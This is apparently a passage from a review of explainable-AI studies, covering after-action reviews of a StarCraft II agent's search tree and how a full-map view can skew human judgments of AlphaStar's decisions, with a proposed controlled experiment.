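An after-action review is a structured discussion that the US Army developed for learning from training exercises. *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) adapted it for assessing an agent. Eleven students reviewed one game of a simplified contest built in StarCraft II. In each round, both players secretly choose which troop-producing buildings to add, and then the troops fight automatically.

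The students stopped at every third decision and went through the same steps:

1. Before watching the next three rounds, they said what they thought should happen.
2. They watched the rounds, described what had happened and suggested why.
3. They looked at the agent's search tree for the latest decision and explained the decision again.
4. They suggested improvements and said whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them.

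The tree showed the agent's four highest-rated actions, the opponent's four best replies to the top one, and the state the agent predicted would follow. It then showed the same for one more round. A neural network estimated the chance of winning from each final state, and the search used these estimates to compare the actions.

One student tested the agent by using the tree to check whether the opponent bought the troops the agent had predicted. Others said that the tree left out better actions, or asked where its numbers came from. The tree showed the network's estimates but not how the network had calculated them.

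The agent searched only two rounds ahead, but several students also saw a long-term plan in its play. One was certain that it was trying to destroy a particular enemy base, and another thought it had followed a plan from the beginning of the game. The agent's estimates of its chance of winning may have favoured actions that helped later, even without a plan.

The tree could also mislead viewers because it showed the opponent's best replies to the agent's action, even though the opponent had to choose before seeing that action. Considering the best replies is a cautious way to search, but a viewer who took them as a forecast would credit the opponent with knowledge it didn't have.

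Only one student said that the review process did not help. Most of the evidence for its benefits comes from students' comments, because Mai and colleagues had no comparison group and did not score the predictions.

*Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, a feature article by Frandzel (2022), describes a later study by the same research team that made a more useful comparison. People used a display of an agent's predicted and actual outcomes to look for its faults. For example, an agent might make bad decisions because it predicts that damaged bases can recover, which the game doesn't allow. When people explored the display however they liked, their success varied widely. With an after-action review, they found far more faults, and more consistently. The study tested whether people can find weaknesses, not just whether they like an explanation. Frandzel doesn't report the number of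 participants or the size of the improvement.

### How a full map can distort judgment

One of AlphaStar's habits shows how much viewers' judgments can depend on the information they have. StarCraft players are wary of sending an army up a narrow ramp because they usually can't see what is waiting at the top, but AlphaStar did this more readily than people do. In one game, MaNa had an army above the ramp and blocked the ramp with a force field, cutting off one of AlphaStar's units from the fight.

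Someone watching with the whole map visible would see the army and might call the climb foolish. Suppose that climbing raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points if the top is empty and lowers it by 15 if an army is there. If the agent's observations imply a 25% chance of an army, the average effect is

$$0.75 \cdot 10 - 0.25 \cdot 15 = 3.75$$

points in the agent's favour. The decision is right, although it will look like a blunder in one game out of four. If the chance of an army is 60%, climbing costs 5 points on average, but it will look clever in two games out of five.

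The experts who criticized AlphaStar thought that climbing ramps was too risky in general, so their criticism did not depend on seeing the army. To find out whether they were right, a researcher would have to estimate how often an army is present when the agent has made similar observations, perhaps with a defogging network.

A full map can also make an agent seem to know too much, as in the earlier example of an agent building defences against aircraft it has not seen.

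The studies differed in what people could see, but none of those in the table compared a full map with the agent's own view.

| Study | What people could see | Did the researchers control the view? |
|---|---|---|
| Students watching a replay | The whole map or one player's view, as they chose | No |
| Commentators on tournament games | The whole map by default, with the option of one player's view | No |
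| Experts on AlphaStar | Whatever they chose to look at in live games and replays | No |
| Saliency maps and reward bars | Everything the agent received | Yes, but nothing was hidden from the agent |
| After-action review with a search tree | The full state, but not the players' choices for the coming round | Yes, but everyone had the same view |

A direct test could use pairs of games that differ only in something the agent has never observed. A researcher would save a game just before the agent reached a ramp, then make one version with an army at the top and one without. The agent would have observed the same things in both versions, so its action probabilities would also be the same.

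Half of the participants, chosen at random, would watch with the full map and the other half with the agent's view. They would estimate how likely the agent was to climb, then see it start to climb and rate the decision before learning the result. They would also say whether the agent knew what was at the top.

If $r$ is the average rating, the effect of the full map is

$$\left(r_{\text{empty}} - r_{\text{army}}\right)_{\text{full map}} - \left(r_{\text{empty}} - r_{\text{army}}\right)_{\text{agent's view}}.$$

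The second difference should be close to zero, because the two versions look the same to the agent. If viewers with the full map gave average ratings of 7 without the army and 3 with it, the effect would be 4 points. The researcher could also compare people's predictions with the network's probabilities. If a viewer thought the agent was less likely to climb when the army was there, they would be treating it as if it could see the army.

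The full map might still help some people predict the agent. The students who lost track of scouting, for example, might have been able to guess from the map what a scout had found. A third group could therefore have the full map and a button for switching to the agent's view, as the commentators did. The button might not correct their judgments, because they would already have seen the army. The agent's view also shows only what it can see at that moment, while AlphaStar's decisions can depend on units its scouts saw minutes earlier.
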